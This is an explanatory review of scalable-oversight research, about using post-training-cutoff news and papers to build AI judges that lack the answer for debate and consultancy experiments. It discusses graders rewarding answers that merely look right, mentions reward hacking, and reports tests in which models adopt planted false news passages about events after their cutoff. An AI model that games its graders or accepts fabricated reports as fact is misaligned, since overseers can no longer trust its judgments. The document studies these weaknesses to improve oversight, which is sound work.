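# Events after a model's training cutoff as a source of knowledge gaps for AI judges

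## Why an experiment needs a judge that does not know the answer

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Many models are trained on human feedback, in which people grade a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they grade highly more frequent. If the graders cannot tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one remedy, debate, in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. The hope is that a capable opponent can refute a false claim more easily than a true one.

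A test of debate needs a question whose answer the researcher can check, debaters who can find that answer, and a judge who cannot find it alone. Such a judge is surprisingly hard to find. One possible way to get one is to ask a language model about events after its training cutoff. The model learns from text that its developer collected up to that date and has read nothing about what happened afterwards, so it should have to rely on better-informed debaters to answer a question about a later election or scientific paper.

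### A model in the person's place

Experiments of this kind derive from a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Sam Bowman and colleagues formalised a year later, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The model under supervision is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group works with the model under some oversight method, and the researcher checks whether the group's judgments match those the experts would make. For instance, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with professional engineers as the benchmark. In practice, an answer key often replaces the experts.

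Studies with human non-experts are slow, because they take weeks to set up and a single hard question can occupy a person for tens of minutes. Bowman therefore suggested "artificial sandwiching", a variant that replaces only the non-expert, using a second language model constrained so that it cannot solve the task by itself. A small model might judge a debate between two larger ones over exam questions, or a model that can take in only short texts might question one that has been given a long text. A researcher can then test a new method in hours. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for one study across nine tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed more than 75,000 decisions by model judges and 507 by people.

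Using a weaker model in place of a human judge has drawbacks, some of which Bowman raised at the outset. If the two models differ only in capability, the weaker one does best by asking the stronger one and believing it, and no oversight takes place. Debate avoids this because one debater always argues for the wrong answer. A harder problem is that two language models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. The weaker judge and the stronger model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had similar architectures and training distributions, and a gap between people and superhuman AI may produce failures that do not appear with such a pair. Carro and colleagues' results give this concern some support, since debate helped their human judges but did little for most of their model judges.

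### What the judge's own knowledge does to the result

A model judge also differs from the person it stands in for because it has been trained on much of the internet, including topics that are obscure to most people. Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question paired a true statement with a false one, so guessing would score 50% on average. The human judges, about half of whom started with a mistaken view of the topic, scored 41.3% before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Before any debate, the model judges scored much higher, with GPT-5.2 at 84.85%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 91.84% and Gemini 3 Flash at 92.93%.

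The knowledge gap is the difference between a judge's informed accuracy and its blind accuracy. Blind accuracy is its accuracy when it sees only the question, without documents, tools or arguments. Informed accuracy is its accuracy when it also has the source that contains the answer. Kenton and colleagues measured both for their reading tasks, under the names "QA without article" and "QA with article". Blind accuracy is the score that debate has to beat. Informed accuracy shows how much there was to gain over that score, which can be much less than the distance to 100%, since a judge may misread even the right document.

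Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time alone and 92% of the time after a debate. It might know 80 answers in every 100 and guess between two options on the other 20, getting 10 of those right. If the debate raises its accuracy on those 20 from 50% to 60%, it gets 12 right, and its total rises from 90 to 92. The same debate would raise a judge that knew none of the answers from 50% to 60% overall. The first judge's knowledge has therefore shrunk a ten-point effect to two points, which takes many more questions to detect. With separate questions in the two conditions, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, a researcher needs roughly 390 questions per condition to tell 50% from 60%, and about 3,200 to tell 90% from 92%.

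Even that assumes the debate never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy could also rise from 90% to 92% because the debate corrected six wrong answers in a hundred and reversed four right ones, or because the judge ignored the arguments and got two more answers right by chance. Expressing the gain as a share of the knowledge gap doesn't help much. If informed accuracy is 95%, the debate has closed two of the five points, or 40% of the gap. That share would fall to 0% if the judge got two fewer questions in a hundred right, and rise to 80% if it got two more right.

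Of the five proprietary models that Carro and colleagues tested without instructing them what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.85% to 90.40%. Gemini 3 Flash gained three points and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, but neither change was statistically significant. A judge that starts at 85% has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct, so it is poorly suited to testing whether debate informs judges.

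The same problem affects consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge can question it before deciding whether to accept the answer. Researchers commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The experiment is supposed to reproduce a situation in which the judge has only the consultant's word and its own questions to rely on, but a judge that already knows the answer can reject a misleading consultant from memory.

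### The training cutoff as a ready-made gap

The experimenter would like a judge that reads and reasons well but does not know the answer to the question being debated. A weaker model may lack the answer, but it is usually weaker at everything else too. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, did no better on the reading tasks with a debate than with the question alone. On tasks without an article, it did worse with a debate, and the researchers thought it was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. At the other extreme, when the judge was the same model as the debaters and nothing was hidden from it, the result "doesn't inform much about scalable oversight".

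Researchers can get roughly such a judge by using a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed until the developer updates the model or releases a successor. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs, notes that major updates to a released model are rare. A post-cutoff question is one whose answer first became public after the judge's training cutoff. The researcher gives the debaters the news report or new paper that contains the answer, and gives the judge only the question. This avoids having to retrain the judge, delete knowledge from it or write fictional articles, and the judge keeps all its ability to follow an argument. Material is plentiful. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) began its search for test questions with 404,019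 records that first became public between July and September 2026 in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature.

An easier method would be prompted ignorance, which means telling a model to act as if it did not know what happened after a given date. The model then has to suppress what it knows, whereas a judge that has never read the answer does not. Li and colleagues decided against prompted ignorance, citing earlier work in which models kept using later knowledge when it was causally relevant to the question, and still recalled memorised figures despite instructions to respect a historical boundary.

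A model can have more than one cutoff date. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" of January 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only the August 2025 date. An experimenter who relied on that date alone would assume the model knew nothing about events in autumn 2025, even though its training data extends past them. Both dates are stated cutoffs, meaning the developer provides them, and they can differ from the measured cutoff, which is estimated by testing the model.

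Another objection to post-cutoff questions is that they create only a gap in information, much as hiding an article from the judge does. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between judge and debaters should ideally come from differences in several capabilities, including reasoning, because superhuman systems will differ from people in more than the documents they have read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a gap in capability, using a judge that sees the whole problem and the proposed answer and has to work out whether the answer holds. Findings about one kind of gap may not apply to the other. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat unaided answering fairly reliably only where the judge lacked a text. Still, human overseers will also face missing information, and new events make that gap easy to create.

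### No belief, a good guess, or an old belief

A judge that has not read about an event may have no belief about it, guess correctly from earlier trends, or hold a belief that used to be true.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, to rate the believability of claims about later events from 1 to 7 while playing simulated American adults. The true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and another model wrote false ones about the same events. True claims scored only 0.28 points higher than false claims for which GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable factual basis, but 1.27 points higher than false claims on topics where it reported some general knowledge. A judge with no reliable factual basis is nearly what the experimenter wants, because if it picks the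 right answer after reading arguments, the arguments are the most likely reason. The remaining 0.28 points may reflect how the claims were worded, since the judge had little other information to use.

A judge can often guess a finding correctly even when it honestly reports not knowing it. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings in which the paper reported an effect. For papers that found no effect, it succeeded only 16% of the time, which suggests that it mostly guesses that the expected effect exists. In a debate, this judge would lean towards the right side on most questions before hearing any arguments, so the debate would get credit for answers the judge would have given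 anyway. On the remaining questions, the honest debater would have to argue for a surprising result against a sensible expectation, which is an unusually hard test of debate.

A model's belief becomes outdated when the facts change after its training cutoff. Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports that such answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones. Across six models, methods that look for uncertainty or likely error identified changed facts barely better than chance. A question can also depend on recent changes without mentioning a date. *LLMLagBench* tested Llama 3.1 on whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action, and the model relied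 on outdated American standards and did not mention a European limit from February 2024.

Telling the judge what year it is may not be enough to correct its outdated beliefs. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* by putting a target year in the prompt. The models stated that year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their choice between past and future tense moved to the target in only 1.7%. This evidence is indirect because the experiment concerned verb tenses, not officeholders, but it suggests that a model can repeat the year it is given and still write as if it were an earlier one.

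On two-option questions where the wrong option is the former officeholder, a judge with an outdated belief can score far below 50%. Debate then has to overcome that belief before it can inform the judge. Carro and colleagues deliberately studied whether debate can do this, but that is a different question from whether debate helps a judge that starts with no belief about the answer.

Average accuracy can hide both what a judge already knows and what it wrongly believes. If a judge scores 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, where its beliefs are outdated, its blind accuracy is exactly 50%, the same as random guessing. Carro and colleagues deliberately produced nearly this pattern by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a correct general belief in half the runs and a false one in the other half. Its accuracy before the debate was 91.41% in the first group and 13.13% in the second,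 for an average of 52.27%. The experimenter therefore has to check each question separately, for instance by asking it several times with the options in both orders, and keep those on which the judge favors neither answer. Removing only the questions that the judge gets right would leave in those it gets wrong because its beliefs are outdated or the result was surprising.

### Guessing, leakage and expiry

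The gap can fail because the judge guesses the answer from things it was allowed to know, which no date can rule out. It can also fail through leakage, which is any route by which information from after the cutoff reaches the judge, such as a search tool or a later round of training. Li and colleagues switched off web search for their models and filtered the literature tools by date. They then checked the dates again, because some databases enter 1 January when they lack the exact day and month, which can make a paper look older than it is.

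The third failure is that questions expire as developers release models with later training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training data cutoff of January 2026, while Li and colleagues' table of developers' dates lists June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 4.7 therefore can't have learned about an event in March 2026 from its training data, but Opus 5.5 may be able to answer a question about it from memory. Li and colleagues say their own questions will stop being post-cutoff once the models' cutoffs move beyond September 2026.

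## News events: two tests of models judging what they cannot have read

Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 gave language models news from after their training cutoffs and recorded which claims they accepted as true. Neither was designed to test debate. Guo and colleagues tested whether a written briefing helps a model tell true claims from false ones when its training data contains nothing about the event. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how readily a model accepts a false news report, and compared recent events with older ones that might appear in its training data.

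### Rating claims about unfamiliar events

Guo and colleagues wanted a defence against misinformation that is too new for anyone to have checked. They sorted the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 48 strategies, such as appeals to fear and misleading statistics, and wrote a briefing from the results. To test whether the briefing helps a judge that has no relevant facts, they needed claims about events too recent to be in GPT-4o-mini's training data, so they picked 20 news topics with developments after the model's stated cutoff of October 2023.

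A date after the training cutoff did not guarantee that GPT-4o-mini lacked knowledge of an event. The researchers asked it what year each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and what specific facts it could recall. It reported reliable knowledge of 12 of the 20. These were ongoing stories, such as climate change, COVID-19 and health scares about 5G masts, that its training data had covered extensively before the latest development. The researchers dropped all 12 from this experiment, leaving eight that included the Paris Olympics, Iran's missile attack on Israel and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, all in 2024.

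A model can sometimes use older knowledge to reject a claim about a new event, so the researchers also checked individual claims. GPT-4o wrote 800 false claims about the eight events, and GPT-4o-mini judged each one and labelled the basis for its verdict. It labelled 398 verdicts as having no reliable basis, 370 as based on general knowledge of the topic, 31 as based on recognising a familiar conspiracy theory, and one as based on recalling a specific fact.

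The share of claims that models had no reliable basis for judging was 55–63% for the Olympics, the bridge collapse, the Iranian attack and Project 2025, a conservative plan for reorganising the US government. For the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos it was only 17%. The forum has attracted conspiracy theories for years, and even without news from 2024, a model can reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people. An experimenter using only Davos claims would have had to discard about five in six.

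The researchers drew 240 of the 800 false claims at random. Of these, 108 had no reliable basis and 122 fell under general knowledge. The researchers then added 40 true claims of similar length, five about each event. GPT-4o-mini simulated 50 adults and, as each one, rated all 280 claims one at a time on the 1-to-7 believability scale.

Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. The gap was 0.28 points for claims it had no reliable basis for judging and 1.27 points for claims it could judge from general knowledge. Both gaps use the same 40 true claims, so the difference between them comes entirely from the false claims, whose ratings averaged 3.75 in the first group and about 2.76 in the second. General knowledge therefore helped the model dismiss implausible claims, but did not necessarily give it any information about what had happened.

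The 50 personas make these averages look more certain than they are, because all 50 are the same model rating the same claims. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.77-point gap, 0.71 to 0.84, reflects only how much the ratings vary between simulated people. The 40 true claims cover eight events, and a different choice of events could easily give a different gap.

### What the judge used instead of facts

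The full briefing describes 13 groups of persuasion strategies, how common each is in misinformation and which ones tend to appear together. It also states that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false, and it contains no information about any of the events. With this briefing, the gap grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and that of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. For the false claims with no reliable basis, the gap grew from 0.28 to 1.66. A prompt that only asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge left the overall gap at 0.77, as one would expect if the model had little relevant knowledge.

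GPT-4o-mini was probably judging mostly by wording, which offered many clues, and partly by a general sense of what is plausible. The true claims are full of specifics such as dates, counts and place names, and one gives the minute when the ship that hit the Baltimore bridge lost power. GPT-4o invented the 240 false claims, and its prompt for 192 of them included guidance on persuasion strategies. The briefing therefore taught the judge to recognise the same techniques that the researchers had given GPT-4o for most of the false claims.

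When the false claims were those with no reliable basis, a randomly chosen true claim scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 60% of the time without the briefing and 78% with it, counting ties as half. A judge that always picked the more believable of two such claims would therefore have a blind accuracy of about 60%, or 78% if it knew what false claims tend to look like, without knowing anything about the events. In a debate experiment, this advantage would be hard to distinguish from knowledge. The experimenter can remove most of it by writing both answers in the same style, ideally with only one name or number changed.

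The researchers also gave a sample of the claims to 749 American adults in July 2026. Without a briefing, they rated true claims 2.05 points higher than false ones, almost the same gap as GPT-4o-mini with the full briefing. The participants had had up to two and a half years to hear about the events. Even on topics they called unfamiliar, their gap was 1.66 points, far above GPT-4o-mini's 0.28 on claims where it reported no basis. The two sets of claims are not identical, but the comparison suggests that a model with an early cutoff can have less information about the news than people who say they have not followed it. The full briefing widened people's gap by only 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant.

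### How far to trust a model's report of its own ignorance

Both checks for ignorance rely on GPT-4o-mini's own answers about its knowledge, and the researchers checked only the false claims one by one. The model's training data may therefore have covered some of the true claims, and part of the 0.28-point gap could come from memory. For example, the model's answers indicated no reliable knowledge of Project 2025, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, set the project up in 2022. Three of the five true claims about it concern things that happened in 1981 or 2022. The organisers of the Paris Olympics had also announced well before October 2023 that the opening ceremony would take place on the Seine.

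A model can also fail to recall something that was in its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) raises this possibility for models trained only on historical text. It tests such models by asking them about an event and by measuring how well they predict a description of it.

Researchers can also infer ignorance from what a model does. For *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) took 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026 and wrote requests for which the person who had died or left office would once have been an obvious suggestion. One request asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book on programming languages. Tony Hoare would have been a natural choice until he died in March 2026. The researchers turned off web search, asked each model three times, and kept a request only if all three answers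 recommended the person. A model that does this is demonstrably acting on the old fact, regardless of how it would answer questions about its own knowledge.

Under this test, only 175 of the 751 departures yielded a usable request for Claude Opus 4.7, and only 115 did for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The test can exclude a request for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as the model preferring another candidate. It also selects questions on which the model has an outdated belief. That suits Phukan and colleagues, who study whether models look for changes, but not an experiment that needs a judge with no belief either way.

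Guo and colleagues' repeat run relies even more on self-report. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, after most of the events happened. It reported no reliable basis for judging 105 of the 240 false claims, almost the same number as GPT-4o-mini. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because GPT-4o had made the claims up and they had never circulated. Even a model that knows an event well can therefore have no basis for judging an invented detail about it.

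Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims 0.88 points above the false ones for which it reported no basis, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 0.28. It gave both kinds of claim higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but a model that had read about the events would also be expected to show a wider gap. The full briefing widened Gemini's gap to 1.96 points. This is evidence that the briefing works on a second model, but it provides little evidence of how a judge behaves when its training ended before the event.

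### A single news report, true or false

Lai and Huang gave the judge evidence and controlled whether it was true. They took their questions from TiEBe, a collection of dated questions about notable world events. One set of 1,827 questions concerns events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the stated cutoffs of the five models that answered them. Another 1,802 concern events between November 2024 and April 2026, and were answered by six models with stated cutoffs between June and October 2024. The developer of one of these six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also states that its public training data extend through November 2024, so the training data and the questions may overlap by a month.

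First, the model gets no passage and must answer from its own knowledge, or reply with a fixed phrase if it does not know. Accuracy on this test, called blind accuracy, ranged from 1.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 10.0% for o4-mini on the later events. The questions are open-ended, so a guess is almost always wrong. The 10.0% partly reflects old knowledge, because some questions linked to a recent event are about an earlier fact. One, attached to an event in April 2026, concerns the office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

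For every question, Gemini 3 Flash then wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. One supports the correct answer, one asserts a plausible false answer, and one leaves the question open. For example, two members of the US Congress tried to form an "America First Caucus" in April 2021, and the false passage calls it the "Freedom First Caucus". The model being tested sees one passage at a time. Each question's false passage is the same under every prompt, so a difference in results between two prompts cannot come from one version being more convincing.

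Gemini 3 Flash, which also wrote the passages, labeled each response as a correct answer, a false adoption, an abstention, or another error. Only a response that gives the planted false answer counts as a false adoption, which separates being misled by the passage from being wrong for another reason. Labels from GPT-5.1, one of the models under test, matched Gemini's on 92% of a sample of 200 responses, but no person checked the labels.

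The baseline prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, warns that the passage may be incorrect, and asks for the answer the model believes when the two conflict. The table gives the results under this prompt, in percent.

| Model | False answer adopted, older events | False answer adopted, later events | Correct with true passage, older events | Correct with true passage, later events |
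|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 94.1 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 86.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6 | not tested | 71.6 |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini changed most. They rejected most false passages about older events but adopted 92.0% and 80.5%, respectively, of the planted answers about later events. Their accuracy with true passages changed much less, so the later passages were not simply harder to read. The two models were much less able to detect that a well-written report was wrong when it covered events after their cutoff. The other three models tested on both periods already adopted the planted answers from about four in five false passages about older events, so their rates had less room to rise.

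Testing a model without a passage may underestimate its knowledge of an event. On older questions that GPT-5.1 could not answer without a passage, it adopted 76.4% of the planted answers, compared with 92.0% for later events. The figures for o4-mini were 53.8% and 80.5%. A model that cannot produce the answer may still have enough information about an older event to reject a false account of it. However, the older and later questions also differ in topic and difficulty, which may explain some of the gap, and the other three models showed little sign of the effect.

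On the later questions, the judges had the wide knowledge gap that a debate experiment needs. The gap between informed accuracy, here meaning accuracy with a true passage, and blind accuracy was smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 70 points, and largest for GPT-5.1, at 82 points.

### A consultant with no opponent

The test with a false passage resembles consultancy, because the judge has a single source and nobody argues the other side. When an event predates the training cutoff, the judge may remember facts that contradict the passage, which partly makes up for the missing opponent. For later events, the judge can only look for problems in the passage itself, and the table shows that this gave little protection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the passage's answer 71.6% of the time whether the passage was true or false. Four of the other five models adopted the planted answer from a false passage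 more often than they gave the correct answer from a true one.

That last difference may have arisen because the planted answers were easier to extract from their passages, or easier for the labelling model to match. It probably does not mean that the models preferred falsehoods, but there is no sign that most of these judges could tell the two kinds of passage apart.

If half the passages about later events were false, the usual split in consultancy experiments, GPT-5.1 would be right 86.9% of the time with a true passage and at most 8.0% with a false one, or no more than about 47% overall. Almost all of its errors would come from believing the source. This is hard to call irrational, since a person who had heard nothing about an event would usually believe one coherent news report too.

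FutureBench differs from real consultancy in that the judge cannot question the passage and does not know that anyone has an incentive to mislead it. A consultant who has to answer follow-up questions might contradict itself. FutureBench also never shows the judge two conflicting passages, so it does not test whether an opponent would help. It does show that a debater arguing for the true answer would have to do more than assert it in equally confident prose, which would give an ignorant judge no reason to prefer that answer.

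When a passage about a later event left the question open, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained 80.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 59.7% and GPT-4.1 mini only 27.0%. When a model did answer, it usually had no knowledge to answer from. In a debate where neither side produced real evidence, a judge like GPT-4.1 mini might still settle on an answer without any sign that it was guessing.

### What an instruction to verify does

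One safeguard is to have the judge check the passage first. Under Lai and Huang's "verify" prompt, the model should check whether the passage is relevant, is consistent with itself and contains enough evidence, and abstain if it fails. The model should base its answer mainly on the passage, but may use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

After the cutoff, this reduced adoption of false answers by 12.0 percentage points in Llama 4 Maverick, 10.7 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.4 in DeepSeek-V3. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it increased adoption by 13.7 points in o4-mini. The reductions came almost entirely from abstentions. A judge that knows nothing about an event can reject a false report of it but has no way to supply the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adopting the planted answer on 247 questions, of which it abstained on 243 and answered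 four correctly.

The same prompt also made the models reject more true reports. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with true passages fell by 19.3 points, from 82.7% to 63.4%, while its false adoption fell by 4.4 points. In all five models where false adoption fell, accuracy with true passages fell by more. In o4-mini, false adoption rose and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. The instruction made most of the models warier of both true and false reports, and none of the six became better at telling them apart.

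Part of the problem is that the verify prompt combines an instruction to check the passage with a rule about which source to trust. On the 902 most recent questions, Lai and Huang tested the rule alone, telling five models to prefer the passage over their own knowledge without checking it. Adoption rose to about 97% in every model. Adoption under the verify prompt was lower than this by 17.5 points in Llama 4 Maverick but only 1.8 in o4-mini, which is why o4-mini still accepted the passage more often than under the baseline prompt. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the two instructions.

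The other part is that a good false passage has none of the faults the checks test for. It contains an answer, is relevant and does not contradict itself. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic problems, where models noticed missing information more reliably than they questioned unsupported information that filled the gap. Madiraju added a premise to each question that the problem did not support. Some premises were useless for the calculation, such as a character's birthplace, and others supplied a missing quantity, such as the price of the goods. Across four models, responses pointed out that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 points less often when the premise supplied the missing quantity.

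This may help explain why models accept a fluent false passage even when asked to verify it, but the evidence is only suggestive. Nobody had told the models to reject premises in the question, so it was reasonable for them to calculate with those premises. When Madiraju asked models to judge finished solutions, the largest one showed the opposite pattern, flagging invented facts more often than missing steps.

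Lai and Huang also tested o4-mini with a prompt that warns of deliberately misleading passages and tells the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On the 902 recent questions, false adoption fell from 82.3% under the baseline prompt to 75.2%, but accuracy with true passages also fell by 2.5 points. The same prompt worked much better on older events in most models, because they already knew correct answers they could use instead.

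### Models from 2026

Most of the models in these two experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and the six models in FutureBench between December 2024 and November 2025. Lai and Huang designed their benchmark so that researchers can add newer events, but their published results include no models released in 2026.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) ran a newer test of the judge's ignorance. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club, a company's chief executive or a clause on a drug label. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and six set-ups of models with downloadable weights. Each claim came in two versions that differed only in the changed value. For example, one version said that Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid, his new club, and the other said that he plays for Manchester City,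 his old one.

Without search, accuracy ranged from 45.7% to 58.4%, excluding claims that a model declined to judge. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike Guo and colleagues' claims, these had matched wording, and most of the advantage over guessing disappeared. Recent models can therefore still have almost no knowledge of news from a few months earlier. On open questions, where a random guess would rarely be right, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 correctly, again excluding abstentions, so it could predict some of the changes or answer correctly in some other way.

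The models behaved differently even though their accuracy was similar, near 50%. In a separate test on 50 athletes who had changed clubs, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the old club in 25 cases without evidence, and Qwen3 8B did so in only one. When the prompt included the athlete's current Wikipedia page, which contained the answer, Gemma 4 31B never endorsed the old club, but Qwen3 8B did so in 8 of 49 cases, more often than without the page. Experimenters should therefore measure each judge's informed accuracy rather than assume it is high.

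GPT-5.6 Luna also endorsed false claims 17.5 points less often when it had to end its reply with one of a fixed set of verdicts, including "cannot verify", than when it answered in free prose. This difference is larger than many of the effects that debate experiments try to detect. A researcher who measured blind accuracy with one format and accuracy after a debate with another could mistake the change of format for an effect of the debate.

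None of this work tests how readily a recent model accepts a false report about an event after its cutoff. Walters et al. and Phukan et al. gave their models real pages and search results, not planted falsehoods. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does use false passages, but on three small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families. Of their 2,350 answers to misleading passages, 59.6% repeated the planted name and 4.3% were correct.

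FutureBench gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will make models question unsupported reports more often, or abstain when they cannot confirm them. GPT-5.1, the most recent of the six models tested, gave the most accurate answers when it had a true passage about an older event. But on events after its cutoff, it accepted false passages about as often as DeepSeek-V3, which was almost a year older.

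## New scientific papers: findings a judge has not read but can often guess

A new scientific paper usually resembles hundreds of older ones, so a judge that hasn't read it can guess its findings more easily than it could guess the details of a bridge collapse it had never heard of. Li and colleagues measured how much this resemblance helps a model while building BioStudyBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce published biomedical findings by analysing public data. They wanted findings that a model could not state without doing the analysis, but these were much rarer than papers published after the models' training cutoffs.

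### From 404,019 records to 25 tasks

Many biomedical results appear as preprints months before journal publication, so a journal's publication date can be later than the date a result became public. Li and colleagues therefore used the earliest date they could find across preprint servers, journal websites and print issues for the 404,019 PubMed records from July to September 2026. This ruled out 95 candidates.

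A simple filter removed reviews, editorials and case reports. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then classified the remaining records in two passes. The first kept studies that analysed existing data and dropped those that collected new data through a trial, survey or laboratory experiment. The second kept studies whose data an agent could obtain and whose abstract made one main claim that a program could score. This left 2,131 studies, about one record in 190. GPT-6 Luna also wrote a neutral question for each study, which named the dataset, the population and the variables but left out the results and hints such as "protective" or "risk factor".

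GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, then tried to guess each finding from the question alone. Another classifier marked down the findings GPT-6 Sol had guessed and checked whether the rest would make sound tasks, which left 35. Two of these were excluded on scientific grounds, and eight had no accessible data. The remaining 25 are about one in 16,000 of the original records. For thirteen, the answer is a number, such as the share of employed Brazilians who work at night. For the other twelve, it is the direction and significance of an association or trend.

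A debate experiment could keep many more papers, including trials and laboratory experiments, because the debaters can read the paper itself and its data need not be public. The experimenter would still have to deal with findings the judge can guess.

### What GPT-6 Sol guessed

In the prompt, GPT-6 Sol had to answer like a senior epidemiologist betting on a result before anyone had run the analysis. It had to give the direction of the effect, whether the effect would be statistically significant, a best numerical guess, the probability that it was right, and whether it recognised the finding. It answered "no" to the last question for 85% of the papers and "unsure" for the other 317.

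Li and colleagues compared these guesses with the main claim in each abstract. For papers that reported an effect, GPT-6 Sol's guesses matched the claim's direction and significance 83% of the time. The rate was 95% for findings the model reported being unsure about and 81% for those it reported not knowing, so discarding every paper it might have recognised would barely lower the match rate. When null results are included, the rate is about 79% for all findings and 77% for those it reported not knowing.

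The model is unlikely to have answered from memory. If some of the papers had been in its training data, they would most likely have been the earliest ones, but the match rate was similar across months, at 85% for papers from July, 82% for August and 83% for September. The model's report that it had not seen the findings was probably accurate, even though it could answer most of the questions.

Its numerical guesses were also good. Of the 1,313 that Li and colleagues could check, 52% fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval, the range of values considered compatible with the study's data. Some of these intervals are wide and so easier to hit, but a judge that can guess this well would often recognise a false figure far from the true one.

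The results varied considerably by data source.

| Data source | Findings of an effect | Direction and significance matched | Numerical guess inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS (US reports of drug side effects) | 29 | 97% | 30% |
| CHARLS (survey of older people in China) | 192 | 93% | 55% |
| MIMIC (US hospital records) | 167 | 90% | 48% |
| NHANES (US health and nutrition survey) | 418 | 87% | 59% |
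| SEER (US cancer registry) | 75 | 83% | 60% |
| Genetic association data | 58 | 62% | 36% |
| All other sources | 734 | 79% | 48% |

Researchers have used several of these sources so often that a new paper often repeats an old one with a slightly different variable. The genetic studies were the hardest to guess. Most use Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited variants as a natural experiment to test whether one trait causes another, and the choice of variants and outcome data varies between studies. FAERS studies had the highest match rate but the lowest numerical accuracy, probably because researchers tend to publish when a drug shows an excess of some side effect, which makes the direction easier to guess than the size.

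The filter had already removed the trials and laboratory experiments, so these rates apply only to reanalyses of existing data, which may be the most predictable kind of biomedical research.

### Why it missed the null results

GPT-6 Sol predicted a significant effect for 61% of the papers that found none, which helps explain why it matched only 16% of null results. It predicted a significant effect for 80% of all papers, so it was only somewhat less likely to predict one when the paper had found none.

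Li and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more readily than null ones. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) gives the bias a simple measure, the "null result gap":

Δ = Pr(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates),

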